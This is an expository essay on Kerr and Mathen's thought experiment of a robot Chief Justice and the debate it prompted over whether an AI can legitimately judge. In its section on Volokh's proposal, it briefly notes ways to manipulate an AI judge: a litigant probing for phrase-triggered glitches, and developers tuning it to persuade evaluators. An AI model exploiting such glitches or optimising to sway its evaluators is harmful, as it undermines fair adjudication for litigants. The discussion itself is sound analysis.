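# "Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot": Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen on whether a machine can be a judge

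## The paper and its imagined robot judge

*Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot* (2014) is a 41-page working paper in legal philosophy by Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, both law professors at the University of Ottawa at the time, about whether a machine could be a judge. They imagine that the Chief Justice of the United States turns out to be a robot, though nobody had noticed anything odd about its opinions, and ask what people should then make of its years on the bench. Kerr and Mathen still doubt that the robot could have been a legitimate judge, for reasons that concern the oath of office, a judge's fitness for the work, and judging as a human activity.

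A judge has legitimacy if others must treat her decisions as binding, even when they are wrong. A properly appointed judge who misreads a statute still binds the parties until a higher court reverses her. A stranger who puts on the robe binds nobody, even if he reads the statute perfectly. Kerr and Mathen's doubts about their robot are mainly about its legitimacy. They allow that an AI may be "functionally able to perform the duties of a judge".

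The robot is also an AI judge that decides cases itself. Software that finds precedents or drafts paragraphs for a human judge to accept or strike out only assists, because the human still makes the decision. The philosopher John Tasioulas (2024) draws the same distinction in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* and concentrates on replacement because it brings out the values at stake more forcefully. Kerr and Mathen's extreme case has the same advantage, but an objection to replacing judges may not apply to helping them.

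### The authors and the conference

Kerr had held the Canada Research Chair in Ethics, Law and Technology since 2001 and had a joint appointment in law, medicine, philosophy and information studies, according to the University of Ottawa's *Our community mourns the passing of Dr. Ian Kerr* (2019). Mathen came to the subject from constitutional law. She litigated equality cases for the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, where she became director of litigation, then taught in New Brunswick before joining the Ottawa faculty in 2011, according to the University of Ottawa's profile *Carissima Mathen*. She has since become a Superior Court judge.

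Kerr and Mathen wrote the paper for We Robot, an annual conference on robots, law and policy. According to netwars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026), Kerr founded the conference with two other law professors, Michael Froomkin and Ryan Calo, to get lawyers and engineers thinking early about the conflicts to come. It first met in Miami in 2012. The third meeting was in Coral Gables, Florida, and the We Robot (2014) programme lists the paper as the opening session on Saturday 5 April, at 8:30 a.m. Unusually, a discussant leads each session at We Robot, presenting the paper's main themes before giving a view of them. Kerr and Mathen's discussant was Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, who did not accept their conclusion.

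The conference site posted the text and a video of the session. The paper reached SSRN, a public repository for scholarly drafts, only on 13 June 2019, about ten weeks before Kerr's death that August. The SSRN record names no journal, and no journal version seems to have appeared. The text also shows its conference origins. Kate Klonick, a legal scholar who reviewed it for Jotwell's memorial collection *Ian Kerr 1965-2019*, mentions a closing joke in which Kerr and Mathen blame their submission deadline for all the issues they had to leave out.

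### The scenario

The paper opens with a two-page story. Chief Justice Roberts is attending a conference at the House of Lords in London when attackers ambush him and try to kidnap him. He is badly injured, and his captors leave him at the Royal London Hospital and speed off. Emergency surgeons operate at once, in breach of US and international protocols, and discover that "his biology ran only skin deep", as Kerr and Mathen put it in their conference summary of the paper.

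Weeks of investigation confirm the Chief Justice's record in every respect but one. "John Roberts" did graduate from Harvard Law School in 1979 and go on to the career the public knew, but he was a machine called John Roberts, Robot, or JR-R. The US Robots and Mechanical Men Corporation (the name recalls the manufacturer in Isaac Asimov's robot stories) had developed JR-R during the years when a human Roberts would have been at high school and college. Its earlier models, the A-series, had already passed the Turing test in secret. The company then combined that artificial intelligence with a lifelike body and began a single long experiment. It sent Harvard a somewhat embellished application, and once Harvard admitted JR-R, the company did not interfere with the robot's moral, legal or social development. JR-R was programmed to "learn how to learn", with no preset politics or agenda apart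 from what Kerr and Mathen call the blind ambitions of a typical first-year law student.

Kerr (2019) explains the purpose of the experiment most clearly in a later retelling, a blog post also called *Chief Justice John Roberts Is a Robot*. The makers wanted to see whether a social robot could integrate into society without human help or oversight. This required complete secrecy, even from the robot, so they programmed it to believe that it was human. JR-R became Chief Justice and wrote or took part in several landmark decisions.

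### What the details take off the table

The story is extravagant, but Klonick warns against mistaking its playfulness for a lack of seriousness. She notes that Kerr and Mathen place it alongside Schrödinger's cat and Plato's ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible. Plato's story removes the fear of getting caught so that readers can ask whether any reason to be just remains. The robot story seems to work the same way, with details that remove the easy reasons for rejecting a machine judge so that readers can see whether any reason remains. Kerr and Mathen do not go through the details one by one in their summary, so this section's account of which detail answers which objection is a reconstruction.

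The thought experiment first removes poor performance as an objection to the robot. JR-R's career is, by stipulation, the one Roberts actually had, so the robot's opinions are, word for word, those the real Court published. Any flaw in their reasoning is also a flaw in the real opinions, so a critic cannot say that the robot did the job worse than Roberts would have.

The Turing test strengthens the same stipulation. In the test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if nobody can distinguish its conversation from a human's. Turing meant the test to stand in for the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to be worth discussing. JR-R has in effect taken a far harder version, with classmates, clerks, senators and fellow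 justices as interrogators over several decades. Kerr and Mathen grant that the robot passes and then ask whether a judge needs something that no such test could detect.

The next objection is programmed bias, the suspicion that engineers who write a judge's code also write its judgments, and that litigants are really appearing before a company. JR-R's makers didn't program any politics into it and never intervened afterwards. It formed its views roughly as a law student does, from teachers, books and colleagues. JR-R could still be prejudiced, because a machine that learns from people can learn their prejudices. But human judges can pick up prejudices in the same way, so the objection gives no reason to single out the robot.

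Kerr and Mathen stipulate that the robot, JR-R, believes it is human, which rules out the objection that it knowingly deceived anyone. A robot that knew what it was and hid this at its confirmation hearing would be unfit for office for the ordinary reason that it had deceived the Senate. JR-R is sincerely mistaken, so it deceives nobody. But the stipulation raises a new objection, that a judge is wrong about something so basic, and Kerr and Mathen use it when they discuss the oath.

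The company, US Robots, lied about its candidate, even if the robot itself didn't, so the President nominated and the Senate confirmed a man who did not exist. A reader who feels that JR-R's tenure was illegitimate may be reacting to this fraud and not to the fact that JR-R was a machine. To test this, suppose US Robots had announced in 2005 what its candidate was, and the Senate had confirmed it anyway. If the tenure still looks illegitimate, the fraud cannot be the explanation. This change also removes the robot's false belief about itself, so any argument that rests on that belief would no longer apply. The altered case seems the better guide to whether machines as such can be judges.

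Kerr and Mathen's remaining question is "whether it matters that a machine generated legal reasons for judgment". Four years later, Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) raised much the same question about a single opinion. In its hypothetical, a court issues a ruling that everyone praises, and then people learn that an AI system wrote it. Should they now reject it because of where it came from? Kerr told Axios that "the process is the point of the exercise" and that how a judge arrives at a decision matters as much as the outcome.

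It is less clear how much Kerr and Mathen think the story proves. Klonick quotes them as offering a *reductio ad absurdum* against every attempt to "displace humans from the activity of judging". A reductio refutes a position by showing that it leads to something absurd. Here the position would be that only the quality of the opinions counts, and the absurd result would be that JR-R was a perfectly good Chief Justice. But that result is strange rather than contradictory, and a reader who can accept the strangeness has no reason yet to give up the position. The story therefore cannot refute the position by itself, and Kerr and Mathen need separate arguments that JR-R lacks something a judge must have.

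Accounts of Kerr and Mathen's conclusion also differ in strength. Balkin (2014), in *John Roberts: Umpire or Robot?*, a blog post written two months after the session, reports them as arguing that robots "cannot be judges", even robots that fool everyone they meet. In their own abstract, they write more cautiously that an AI "may not be able" to follow rules in the way the job requires, and that they are "skeptical" that it could justify a decision. This weaker claim is easier to defend.

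### Why Roberts

Kerr and Mathen begin their summary by assuring readers that the title "is not pejorative". They had reason to, since *robot* is often an insult in American judicial writing. *Robots in American Law*, a study of how courts think about robots, points out that judges protest that they need not apply the law robotically. Readers could also apply the label to Roberts more easily than to any other judge then sitting, because of something he had told the Senate in 2005.

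Roberts came before the Judiciary Committee only months after the parties had reached a truce over President Bush's nominees, some of whom Democrats had been blocking as too ideological. Roberts presented the judge's role as free of ideology. "Judges are like umpires," he said. "Umpires don't make the rules, they apply them." His job would be to call balls and strikes, not to pitch or bat. *The Limits of Law*, a textbook chapter that starts from the exchange, gives some of the criticism that followed. The constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky objected that the Supreme Court, unlike an umpire, creates rules that others play by. At her own confirmation hearing in 2010, Elena Kagan said the comparison had its limits, because some listeners could wrongly take it to mean that law is "a kind of robotic enterprise" with no judgment in it.

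So the idea that an umpire-like judge could be a robot was already circulating when Kerr and Mathen wrote. Their abstract and conference summary don't make that connection or mention baseball. Balkin made it in the title of his post, and a year later the journalist Sean Braswell spelled it out in an article that Blackman (2015) quotes at length in *All Rise For Chief Justice Robot!*. Braswell reasoned that if an appellate judge just calls balls and strikes, a computer could do the work better, without political bias, infirmity or ugly confirmation battles. The real Roberts also promised the senators, "I have no agenda," and JR-R has no agenda programmed in, a parallel that may or may not be deliberate.

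The real Roberts does not accept Braswell's inference. In his 2023 report on the federal courts, he considered whether judges were about to become obsolete because of AI and answered "I am sure we are not", as The Akron Legal News reported in *Chief Justice Roberts weighs in on AI and the law* (2024). Commentators at Above the Law quickly compared this with his balls-and-strikes analogy in *Roberts Explains That Artificial Intelligence Can't Replace Judges* (2024).

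Kerr and Mathen use an older phrase for the umpire's kind of judging, "mechanical jurisprudence", in a new sense. The American jurist Roscoe Pound made it famous in 1908 as the title of an article against courts that deduced their results from fixed concepts and ignored the consequences. Pound was criticizing human judges who reasoned like machines, whereas Kerr and Mathen mean a coming era in which people delegate at least some legal knowledge and decision-making to actual machines, whether as assistants or as judges. JR-R is a machine, but nothing in the story suggests that it judges mechanically in Pound's sense, or at any rate more mechanically than the real Roberts does. Klonick reports that Kerr and Mathen wanted to get past the "traditional caricatures" of AI and law, and a robot that judged purely by deduction would have been one of those.

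This makes their task harder than a rebuttal of Braswell would be. Kerr and Mathen's central contention is that judges do more than follow a path that legislators and the framers of the constitution have already cleared, so they reject the condition on which Braswell's argument depends. But even if they are right, it doesn't follow that a robot cannot judge. A robot might do the additional work too, and JR-R, with its landmark decisions, appears to have done it. Kerr and Mathen have to explain what that work consists of, and why a machine that produced all the right words had not done it.

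## Kerr and Mathen's case against the robot judge

Kerr and Mathen examine JR-R's oath, its grasp of rules and its place in the community it judges, looking for what the robot lacks. Kerr says in his 2019 post that they draw mainly on H.L.A. Hart, Ludwig Wittgenstein and Cass Sunstein. The paper's abstract covers each argument in about a sentence, so the fuller versions below are reconstructions, based mostly on those thinkers' own work.

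### The oath of office

The US Constitution sets almost no conditions for a Supreme Court justice. A president must be a natural-born citizen of at least 35, and members of Congress must meet age, citizenship and residence requirements. A justice need not even be a lawyer. The President nominates, the Senate consents, and the justice then serves "during good Behaviour", which in practice means until death, retirement or impeachment. JR-R got through this process. But Article VI also binds every judicial officer "by Oath or Affirmation, to support this Constitution". The judge has to meet this condition personally, which is probably why Kerr and Mathen find the oath the most promising constitutional ground for a challenge.

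An oath is a kind of promise, and to make one, the speaker must intend to take on an obligation and understand what an obligation is. Actors who exchange vows on stage don't marry each other, and a parrot that had learned the judicial oath wouldn't be bound by it. Kerr and Mathen write that a robot programmed to believe it is human "cannot express the moral intent" that gives such an act its meaning. This is their firmest claim; they hedge their arguments about rules and justification.

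But JR-R, unlike an actor or a parrot, meant what it said. Federal officers swear that they take on their obligation "without any mental reservation or purpose of evasion", and JR-R had neither. If its oath was still defective, the reason must be its false belief about itself, or the fact that a company planted that belief.

False beliefs about oneself don't usually invalidate a promise. If a judge was switched at birth and grew up with somebody else's name and family history, her oath still binds her. A mistake like this matters when it affects whether the speaker can keep the promise, as when a man promises his brother a kidney without knowing that he was born with only one. JR-R promised to "administer justice without respect to persons", so its mistake matters if only humans can do that. Kerr and Mathen argue something close to this, but under the headings of fitness and community. The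 oath argument seems to depend on those arguments and add little of its own.

US Robots' role in making JR-R believe it was human also does not obviously matter. Children learn that they are human from other people, and hardly any of them check. The company determined what JR-R believed about its own body but did not interfere with its moral and legal development, so its commitment to the law came from the same sources as any other graduate's.

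If the only defect in JR-R's oath were its false belief that it is human, the defect would also be easy to repair. In January 2009 the real Roberts misplaced a word while administering the presidential oath to Barack Obama, and the two men repeated it at the White House the next day. Someone could likewise tell JR-R the truth and ask it to swear again. If Kerr and Mathen would reject the second oath too, their objection is that machines can't have moral intent at all, and JR-R's belief that it was human is irrelevant. If they would accept it, their objection doesn't apply to an AI that knows what it is.

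JR-R might still have a judge's duties even if its oath is void. In an essay on whether judges have a moral duty to enforce the law, Reeves reports the legal theorist Steven Burton's view that the duty rests on consent, on the oath, and on the office being a public trust. If JR-R's oath is void, its consent may be too. But the public trust concerns the purpose of the office and the people who depend on it, regardless of what goes on in the holder's mind.

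### JR-R's past rulings

Under the de facto officer doctrine, US courts treat the acts of a judge or other official who held office and appeared to be properly appointed as valid, even if a defect in the appointment is discovered later. The doctrine protects people who relied on those acts. In *Ball v. United States* (1891), for example, the Supreme Court would not let defendants dispute the authority of a visiting judge who had continued to sit after the judge he was replacing died.

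The Court has since limited the doctrine. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995) it gave relief to a member of the Coast Guard who had objected promptly to how two of his appeal judges were appointed. In *Nguyen v. United States* (2003) one of the three appeal judges came from a territorial court and lacked life tenure. Nobody had objected during the appeal, but the majority thought the defect was more than a technicality and threw out the decision.

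Being a robot is hardly a technicality either, so a litigant whose case was still open when the news arrived from London would have a serious argument. Cases that had been closed for years would very probably stand. Whether Roberts's vote was valid could matter a great deal. In 2012 the Court upheld the Affordable Care Act's requirement to buy health insurance by five votes to four, with Roberts in the majority. Without his vote the Court would have split evenly, which would have left in place the lower court's ruling striking the requirement down.

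The doctrine allows courts to treat JR-R's rulings as binding, for the sake of everyone else, without deciding whether a robot can be a judge. It does not make JR-R a legitimate Chief Justice, since it applies only where something was wrong with the appointment. Balkin may have had something similar in mind when he responded to the paper by arguing, half in jest, for "a canon of avoidance", the American legal practice of not deciding a constitutional question when a case can be decided on other grounds.

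### Hart and the internal point of view

Kerr and Mathen's second argument, about fitness, is that an AI may do everything a judge does and still lack the "internal perspective" that people expect of human judges. The idea comes from Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher who wrote *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example of a rule that forbids vehicles in the park can illustrate it.

Somebody who watched the park gate from a window for a year would learn that drivers stop there and that those who drive in tend to get fined, and she would become very good at predicting both. Hart calls this the external point of view. A visitor who accepts the rule leaves her car outside because of the rule. She thinks that a driver who goes in has done wrong, and she would admit the same about herself. Hart calls this the internal point of view and says it involves a "critical reflective attitude" to a pattern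 of behavior as a common standard. Knowlton (2023), in *HLA Hart's Concept of Law and the Problem with Computerized Officials*, uses Hart's similar example of a traffic light. An outside observer sees a red light as a sign that drivers will stop, while the drivers see it as a reason to stop.

The difference matters when an ambulance or a child in a pedal car arrives at the gate. The word "vehicle" plainly covers a family car but doesn't settle these cases, so a judge has to ask what the rule is for. The woman at the window can only predict what the judge will say. The judge can't settle the question that way, because she would be predicting her own decision, and on the highest court there is nobody above her to predict either. If an AI can only predict, like the woman at the window, it isn't fit to judge, however accurate its predictions are.

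Knowlton argues that computerized officials are in just this position. For Hart, a legal system exists only if its officials accept the rules about making, changing and applying law. Knowlton thinks this acceptance requires self-criticism, which machines are incapable of. In her view, a machine may register that an answer was wrong, but it cannot reflect on why, and someone else has to point out the error. She imagines computerized legislators that add a new rule whenever they detect enough public hostility to some kind of behavior. These legislators would track social norms without understanding why people follow them.

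Part of this is now out of date. Language models now find and correct mistakes in their own drafts without anyone pointing them out, and can explain what went wrong. Anyone who denies that this is real self-criticism is no longer objecting to something the machine fails to do.

JR-R makes the difficulty worse. Hart expected people to show the internal point of view in what they say and do, above all by criticizing others and themselves and by demanding that others conform. JR-R did these things as part of the job. When the Court overruled two of its precedents in *Citizens United* in 2010, Roberts wrote a separate opinion about when it should abandon its past decisions. In the story, JR-R wrote that opinion. Hart also required little of people's motives, allowing that officials might accept the rules out of long-term self-interest, habit, or a mere wish to do as others do.

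Hart's claim was also about what officials in general must do for a legal system to exist. The system would survive if one justice in nine applied the law without accepting its rules, and Knowlton limits her argument to a system run entirely by computers. Hart's theory alone therefore does not show that a particular judge is unfit. Kerr and Mathen could argue that each judge owes litigants the acceptance that Hart required of officials as a group. That seems plausible, but it is a moral claim about judges and does not follow from Hart's account of law.

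### Wittgenstein and "add 2"

Wittgenstein raises a harder problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher trains a pupil to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil gets everything right up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher protests, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. His earlier answers could not have revealed the trouble, because they fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000, then add 4". Any record of correct answers, however long, fits more than one rule, and it doesn't prove that the pupil was following any rule at all.

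JR-R's career might be like the numbers below 1,000. Its opinions fit the law as lawyers understand it, but they also fit any number of strange alternative rules that would give a different result in some future case. Kerr and Mathen could say that behavior of this kind merely matches the rules, while a judge has to follow them.

But every human judge also has a finite record that fits endlessly many rules. Wittgenstein did not think looking inside the pupil's head would help, because any formula or image found there would itself need interpreting. He held that following a rule is a practice in which people train one another, correct mistakes, and come to agree about what counts as going on in the same way. Hart's account of law is similarly social, and Mandel defends it on that ground in *Dworkin, Hart, and the Problem of Theoretical Perspective*. If rules depend on public practice, JR-R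 has about as good a claim to be following them as anyone. Its professors marked its exams, higher courts could reverse it when it sat on the court of appeals, and for decades other lawyers accepted that it was going on in the same way as they were.

Wittgenstein himself suggests a reply. He thought that training works only because learners already share certain natural reactions. When somebody points, we look from the wrist toward the fingertip and beyond, and a creature that looked the other way would be very hard to teach. A machine might reach the right answers without sharing these reactions, and then diverge from us in a case unlike any it had handled. This is a good reason to be cautious with a new machine, but it is weaker against JR-R, because unfamiliar cases make up much of the Supreme Court's work.

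To exclude JR-R as unfit, then, Kerr and Mathen seem to need a quality that its work as a judge could never show it to have or lack. Morrison (2020) proposes "true intelligence" in *Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom*, and argues that machines lack it and so may be unable to meet some requirements of the US Constitution. Morrison relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows instructions for matching Chinese symbols to one another. People outside the room take his written replies for those of a native speaker, although he understands none of them. If Searle is right about machines, JR-R may have written decades of law without understanding any of it. But senators, colleagues and litigants could then never check whether a judge was fit, and they would be crediting human judges with fitness only because they assume that other people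 have minds like their own.

### Justification and the choice of a principle

Kerr and Mathen call justification an "inherently moral exercise", and they doubt that an AI could perform it. Ten years later Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, cited their paper as an example of the intuition he was trying to defend. He imagines a monster that uses only patterns in earlier texts to predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. It rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the monster can truthfully answer only that certain strings of letters tend to follow others. A human judge would be giving the same sort of answer if she explained a harsh sentence by saying that she had missed lunch. Such an answer might correctly identify what caused a ruling, but it wouldn't tell Tom why he *ought* to pay.

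Afrouzi requires only that the judge's reasons be an attempt to justify the result, even if they are bad reasons. His monster fails this test because he stipulates that it can only predict. Kerr and Mathen don't stipulate this about JR-R, which learned law as a student does. The monster example therefore can't settle whether JR-R reasons or only predicts, which is the point in dispute.

In *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, Sunstein (2001) explains better what the moral part of the work might be. He asks whether computers can reason by analogy, as lawyers do when they argue from past cases. His example is an airline that fires a copilot for refusing to fly a plane he thinks is unsafe. Employers in the state may generally fire people for any reason or none. The courts have made exceptions for workers who refuse to commit a crime, claim compensation for an injury or help the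 police, but not for those who smoke on the premises, report a bank's possible violations or campaign for a candidate the boss dislikes.

A program called HYPO, which the computer scientist Kevin Ashley built for trade-secret disputes, could retrieve similar precedents, rank them and list their similarities and differences. Sunstein objects that which precedent is closest to the copilot's case depends on the principle one applies. One possible principle is that employers may never fire someone for reasonably judging that a step is necessary to save lives. Another is that they may always fire someone for refusing a reasonable, job-related order that involves no crime. Both fit every precedent, but they give opposite results. A court has to decide which principle is better, and that depends partly on facts, such as whether the first would make flying safer or just give copilots a veto, and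 partly on the legal system's other commitments. HYPO could not make that judgment, so Sunstein concludes that it could not really reason by analogy.

This supports Kerr and Mathen's view that judges do more than follow what others have already laid down. It gives much less support to the claim that a machine can't do that further work. Sunstein answered "Not yet" to the question of whether computers can engage in legal reasoning, and he described this as a claim about the technology of the time. He expressly left open the possibility that programs might one day generate competing principles and give grounds for preferring one. Language models now do this on request, well or badly, and JR-R must have done it in many of its opinions.

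Kerr still saw a firm limit to machine judging in 2018, when he told Axios that "everything is in the practice". In the reporter's paraphrase, he cited Hart for the view that machines can know what is, which they draw from their training data, but not what ought to be, which takes a broader moral understanding of the world. At best, then, an AI judge would apply existing law perfectly and never move it forward. Ryan Calo, the law professor who co-founded We Robot, added that an algorithm could have produced *Korematsu*, the 1944 decision that upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, but would not have known decades later that it had been wrong.

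The same year, the real Roberts wrote in an opinion that *Korematsu* "was gravely wrong the day it was decided". American legal writing is full of claims about what ought to be, so a machine trained on it would have been trained on that verdict many times. Kerr would presumably answer that the machine has learned only that people condemn *Korematsu*, which is one more fact about what is. He may be right, but most people also learn to condemn it from others, and it is unclear in their case too what makes a borrowed opinion one's own.

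Kerr's other remark, that the process is "the point of the exercise", is easier to defend. He was opposing the view that persuasive opinions are enough, which Volokh (2019) set out at length in *Chief Justice Robots*. In *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, Chesterman, Bennett Moses and Pagallo give one reason to side with Kerr. For some questions, the answer may matter less than how and why someone reached it, and whom the people affected can hold to account. In *Justice Not Found*, Paar (2026) grants that AI can now summarize evidence and state the law like a judge, but denies that it can effectively take over the role. But JR-R went through the whole process. It sat through argument, conferred with colleagues and signed its opinions, and Congress could have impeached it. Kerr therefore needs to show that the process is empty when a machine goes through it, and for this he and Mathen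 turn to community.

### Membership of the community

In his 2019 post, Kerr calls the third area "the law as integrity". The phrase recalls the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that judges should read a community's past decisions as expressing a coherent set of principles and carry those principles forward. On this view, a judge who justifies a ruling speaks for the community and tells the losing party what its members are committed to. It seems that only a member of the community can do that.

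An example from Joseph Raz, another Oxford philosopher of law, makes the idea more persuasive. A Catholic who is an expert in rabbinical law can tell a less learned Jewish friend what he ought to do. The Catholic may be right every time without accepting any of the rules himself, but no rabbinical court would appoint him as a judge. An AI might likewise know a community's rules perfectly and still lack the standing to apply them.

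But state courts don't always insist on membership. Jamaica's final appeals still go to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, where British judges decide them, and Hong Kong's highest court has long included judges from Britain and Australia. Many people in the Caribbean dislike the London arrangement, and several states there set up their own court, which opened in 2005. So people do want judges from their own community, but countries can do without them and still treat the judgments as binding. Kerr and Mathen could answer that British judges at least belong to the wider human community. But then the requirement is simply to be human, and they would still need to explain why a judge must be human.

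They could instead say what membership consists of and show that JR-R falls short. Citizenship can't be the test, since the Constitution doesn't require justices to be citizens. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, notes that human judges live in the real world and absorb its norms, which then shape their reasoning. This counts against a program on a server, but JR-R lived among Americans for decades. Chamberland (2024), in *Automating the science and art of judging*, borrows a stricter test from the computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann, who was asking whether machines can make art. The test is whether the judge is a "social agent", someone who is worthy of empathy and ethical consideration and has emotional attachments to others, often mutual ones. Chamberland thinks that chatbots don't yet qualify. JR-R's friends and clerks were surely attached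 to it, but the story leaves open whether it was attached to them or only behaved as if it were. The same uncertainty affects a proposal by two American law professors, reported in Jotwell, that those who judge should themselves be open to judgment.

Balkin recalls that the discussion in Florida covered what it means to be a member of a community as well as a judge. Membership of most communities depends partly on recognition by the other members. Americans had treated JR-R as one of them since its student days, without knowing it was a robot. After the discovery in London, they could withdraw that recognition or knowingly renew it, and Kerr and Mathen's requirement would not settle which they should do.

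## The case for judging an AI by its decisions, and the replies

Most of what Kerr and Mathen find missing in JR-R would never show in its opinions. Volokh, a law professor at UCLA when he wrote *Chief Justice Robots*, sees that as a reason to ignore what is missing. He thinks people should assess an AI judge by the quality of its decisions and opinions, not by how it produces them. This view can be called the output test. He words it as "Consider the Output, Not the Method" in the published article and as "Evaluate the Result, Not the Process" in the draft he had posted on his blog. He compares judging with medicine, where he thinks doctors should use a machine that diagnoses patients reliably, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

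He had already picked his title when he learned that Kerr and Mathen, and later Braswell, had made similar puns, and he admits he couldn't bring himself to give it up.

An AI judge's output has to include reasons. People may trust a human judge because they know something of her character, but they can base their trust in an AI judge only on its written justifications. Volokh would therefore expect it to write more opinions than human judges, who often rule on a motion in a single line.

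### Volokh's contest

Volokh calls his proposed contest the Modified John Henry Test, after the railroad worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill, won, and died. A state considering an AI appellate judge would recruit about ten human judges of ordinary ability and give them and the program the same ten or so cases. Every contestant would write an opinion in every case. About ten experts, perhaps retired judges, would then read the opinions without knowing who wrote them and report which ones they found persuasive. The program would pass if it did at least as well as the average human.

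Volokh compares an AI with the average human doing the job, because the railroad could never have hired a whole crew of workers as good as John Henry. But the average has to be taken from the people the AI would compete with. For a seat on the Supreme Court, those are experienced, respected appellate judges.

Volokh measures persuasion because experts often disagree about which ruling is correct, and many lawyers doubt that every case has one correct answer. Each evaluator can still say whether an opinion convinced her. She has to agree with the result, not just admire the craftsmanship. If she does agree, Volokh thinks she can't sensibly complain that the opinion's author is bad at judging.

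The program uses the same measure to decide a case. For each possible result, it writes the most persuasive opinion it can and estimates how persuasive that opinion is. It then adopts the result whose opinion scores highest. So a program that can write winning briefs for either side needs little more to be a judge. Volokh expects this to be the most controversial claim in his article.

It also seems the most vulnerable, because if a program can persuade the panel of either result, persuading them of one is no evidence that the result is right. Volokh responds to worries about manipulation by saying that retired judges have spent decades resisting professional persuaders. But those persuaders were human, and the developers of an AI judge would be tuning it to convince this kind of reader. It would help to show the evaluators the program's best opinion for the opposite result as well. Volokh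 proposes something similar at an earlier stage of his plan, where an AI staff attorney drafts an opinion for each outcome and a human judge chooses between them.

Questions of fact need a different contest. The human judges and the program watch recorded testimony from cases in which the organizers know what happened, for instance because conclusive evidence turned up later. Whoever finds the truth most often wins.

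Volokh would introduce AI judges gradually. Software would start as a courtroom interpreter, then write briefs, then draft opinions for judges, and only later decide cases itself. A law firm similarly promotes an associate to partner once her work no longer needs checking. Businesses that agreed to AI arbitration could let software decide their disputes before any court did.

### Hacking and new law

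Volokh makes his proposal conditional on the program being secure. Criminals can already bribe or threaten human judges, but they would gain far more by corrupting a single program that might decide every case in a jurisdiction. A program might also have a glitch that makes it favor whoever uses a certain phrase. If the state published the program, an advocacy group could test it for bias by changing only the defendant's race in a sample case, but a rich litigant could also run thousands of versions of an argument until one set off a glitch. Volokh suggests using several independently designed programs as checks on one another, but he doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

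Volokh also concedes that AI may never be good at predicting how people will respond to a new rule, which a court has to do when it makes law. His contest is a poorer measure of decisions that make new law, because evaluators can find a forecast persuasive even if it turns out to be wrong. He would still use the contest because he knows of nothing better. Because evaluators differ in their politics and their views on how to read a constitution, he would accept a panel of elected politicians, with a new contest every three years.

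Finally, he suggests that an all-human "Highest Constitutional Council" could review the AI court's decisions on the most divisive questions, such as abortion. Chief Justice Robots would then do about 90 percent of the real Roberts's job.

This concession may weaken Volokh's case more than he thinks. He says that people might want humans to decide such questions however good the AI's decisions seem. But that is an objection to who decides, and the output test was meant to exclude objections of that kind. If it has force in an abortion case, Volokh needs to explain why it has none when a court takes a child away from her parents. He explains the difference by saying that the great constitutional cases call for moral or political judgment more than for legal reasoning. Kerr and Mathen would not accept that division, because they think that justifying any legal decision is a moral exercise.

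### Volokh's answer to Kerr and Mathen

Besides borrowing a pun, Volokh quotes a passage in which Kerr and Mathen, following Wittgenstein, write that to follow rules is "to adopt a particular form of life". They argue that an AI has had no childhood, adolescence or early adulthood, so it does not share the history of the people whose customs make up the legal system. This applies to JR-R, whose life among people began at law school. They add that a rule-follower must be able to attach "normative weight" to behavior that accords with the rule, meaning to treat it as what one ought to do.

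Volokh answers with two imaginary machines. Engineers have programmed Judge Hal with the rules of law and instructions for applying them. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the binding precedents, which hardly looks like following rules. If the panel finds Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, Volokh would appoint Robby. "Rule-following is as rule-following does," he writes. He treats the oath the same way, as a means of getting fair decisions. If tests show that an AI decides fairly, he argues, it doesn't need to take an oath. To those who want wise and compassionate judges, he replies that litigants need the judgments to be wise and compassionate.

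None of this shows that an AI can follow a rule, or swear an oath and mean it. Volokh replies that this doesn't matter, a reply Kerr and Mathen had anticipated. They describe the view that people will have to choose AI over human experts once AI has the better record, but they decline to endorse it.

JR-R would do exactly as well in Volokh's contest as the real Roberts, because its opinions are his. On Volokh's view, JR-R is therefore good enough to be a judge, and Kerr and Mathen's doubts about its fitness are irrelevant.

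But the two papers are closer on whether JR-R was entitled to the office it held. Volokh reads the present Constitution as providing for human judges, partly because it requires them to take an oath and receive a salary, and he thinks AI judges would need an amendment. He would presumably agree that JR-R had no right to be Chief Justice in 2005, but he would disagree with Kerr and Mathen about whether to pass the amendment. JR-R might also fail his security condition, because one company built it in secret, and outside the story a court would have only the company's word that it never interfered with JR-R.

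### The syntax monster

Many objections to AI judges depend on what machines get wrong. Crootof, for example, wrote in 2019 that the ideal AI judge was infeasible without a breakthrough in machine intelligence or a complete change in what people value in the common law. Such objections weaken as machines improve. Afrouzi wants an objection that will hold even then, so he concedes to Volokh, for the sake of argument, that a machine could write opinions that match a good human judge's word for word, including the reasons.

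That machine is the syntax monster, which ordered Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. Its opinion may cite a contract and a precedent, as a human judge's would, but it mentions the contract because judges in such cases tend to, not because the contract was its reason for ruling against Tom. Afrouzi compares this to a ruling issued without reasons, for which bystanders later think up a good defense. He thinks it makes no difference if the monster writes the defense itself.

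He accepts prediction in some settings. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts the market, because the economist also relies on causes and correlations. It could even write the next day's book review in place of the newspaper's critic, since nobody needs to know what the review was based on. Tom's case is different because a court is telling him what he ought to do, and he can ask why.

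If the printed reasons are good, Tom might still wonder why he should care. Afrouzi's best answer concerns cases where the law allows more than one result. An equally good opinion could then have gone Tom's way, so the reasons in this one can't show that he had to lose. He has to accept the result partly because a defensible process produced it, and Afrouzi thinks a process based on reasons is easier to defend than one based on correlations. This argument about legitimacy would apply even if the monster never made a mistake.

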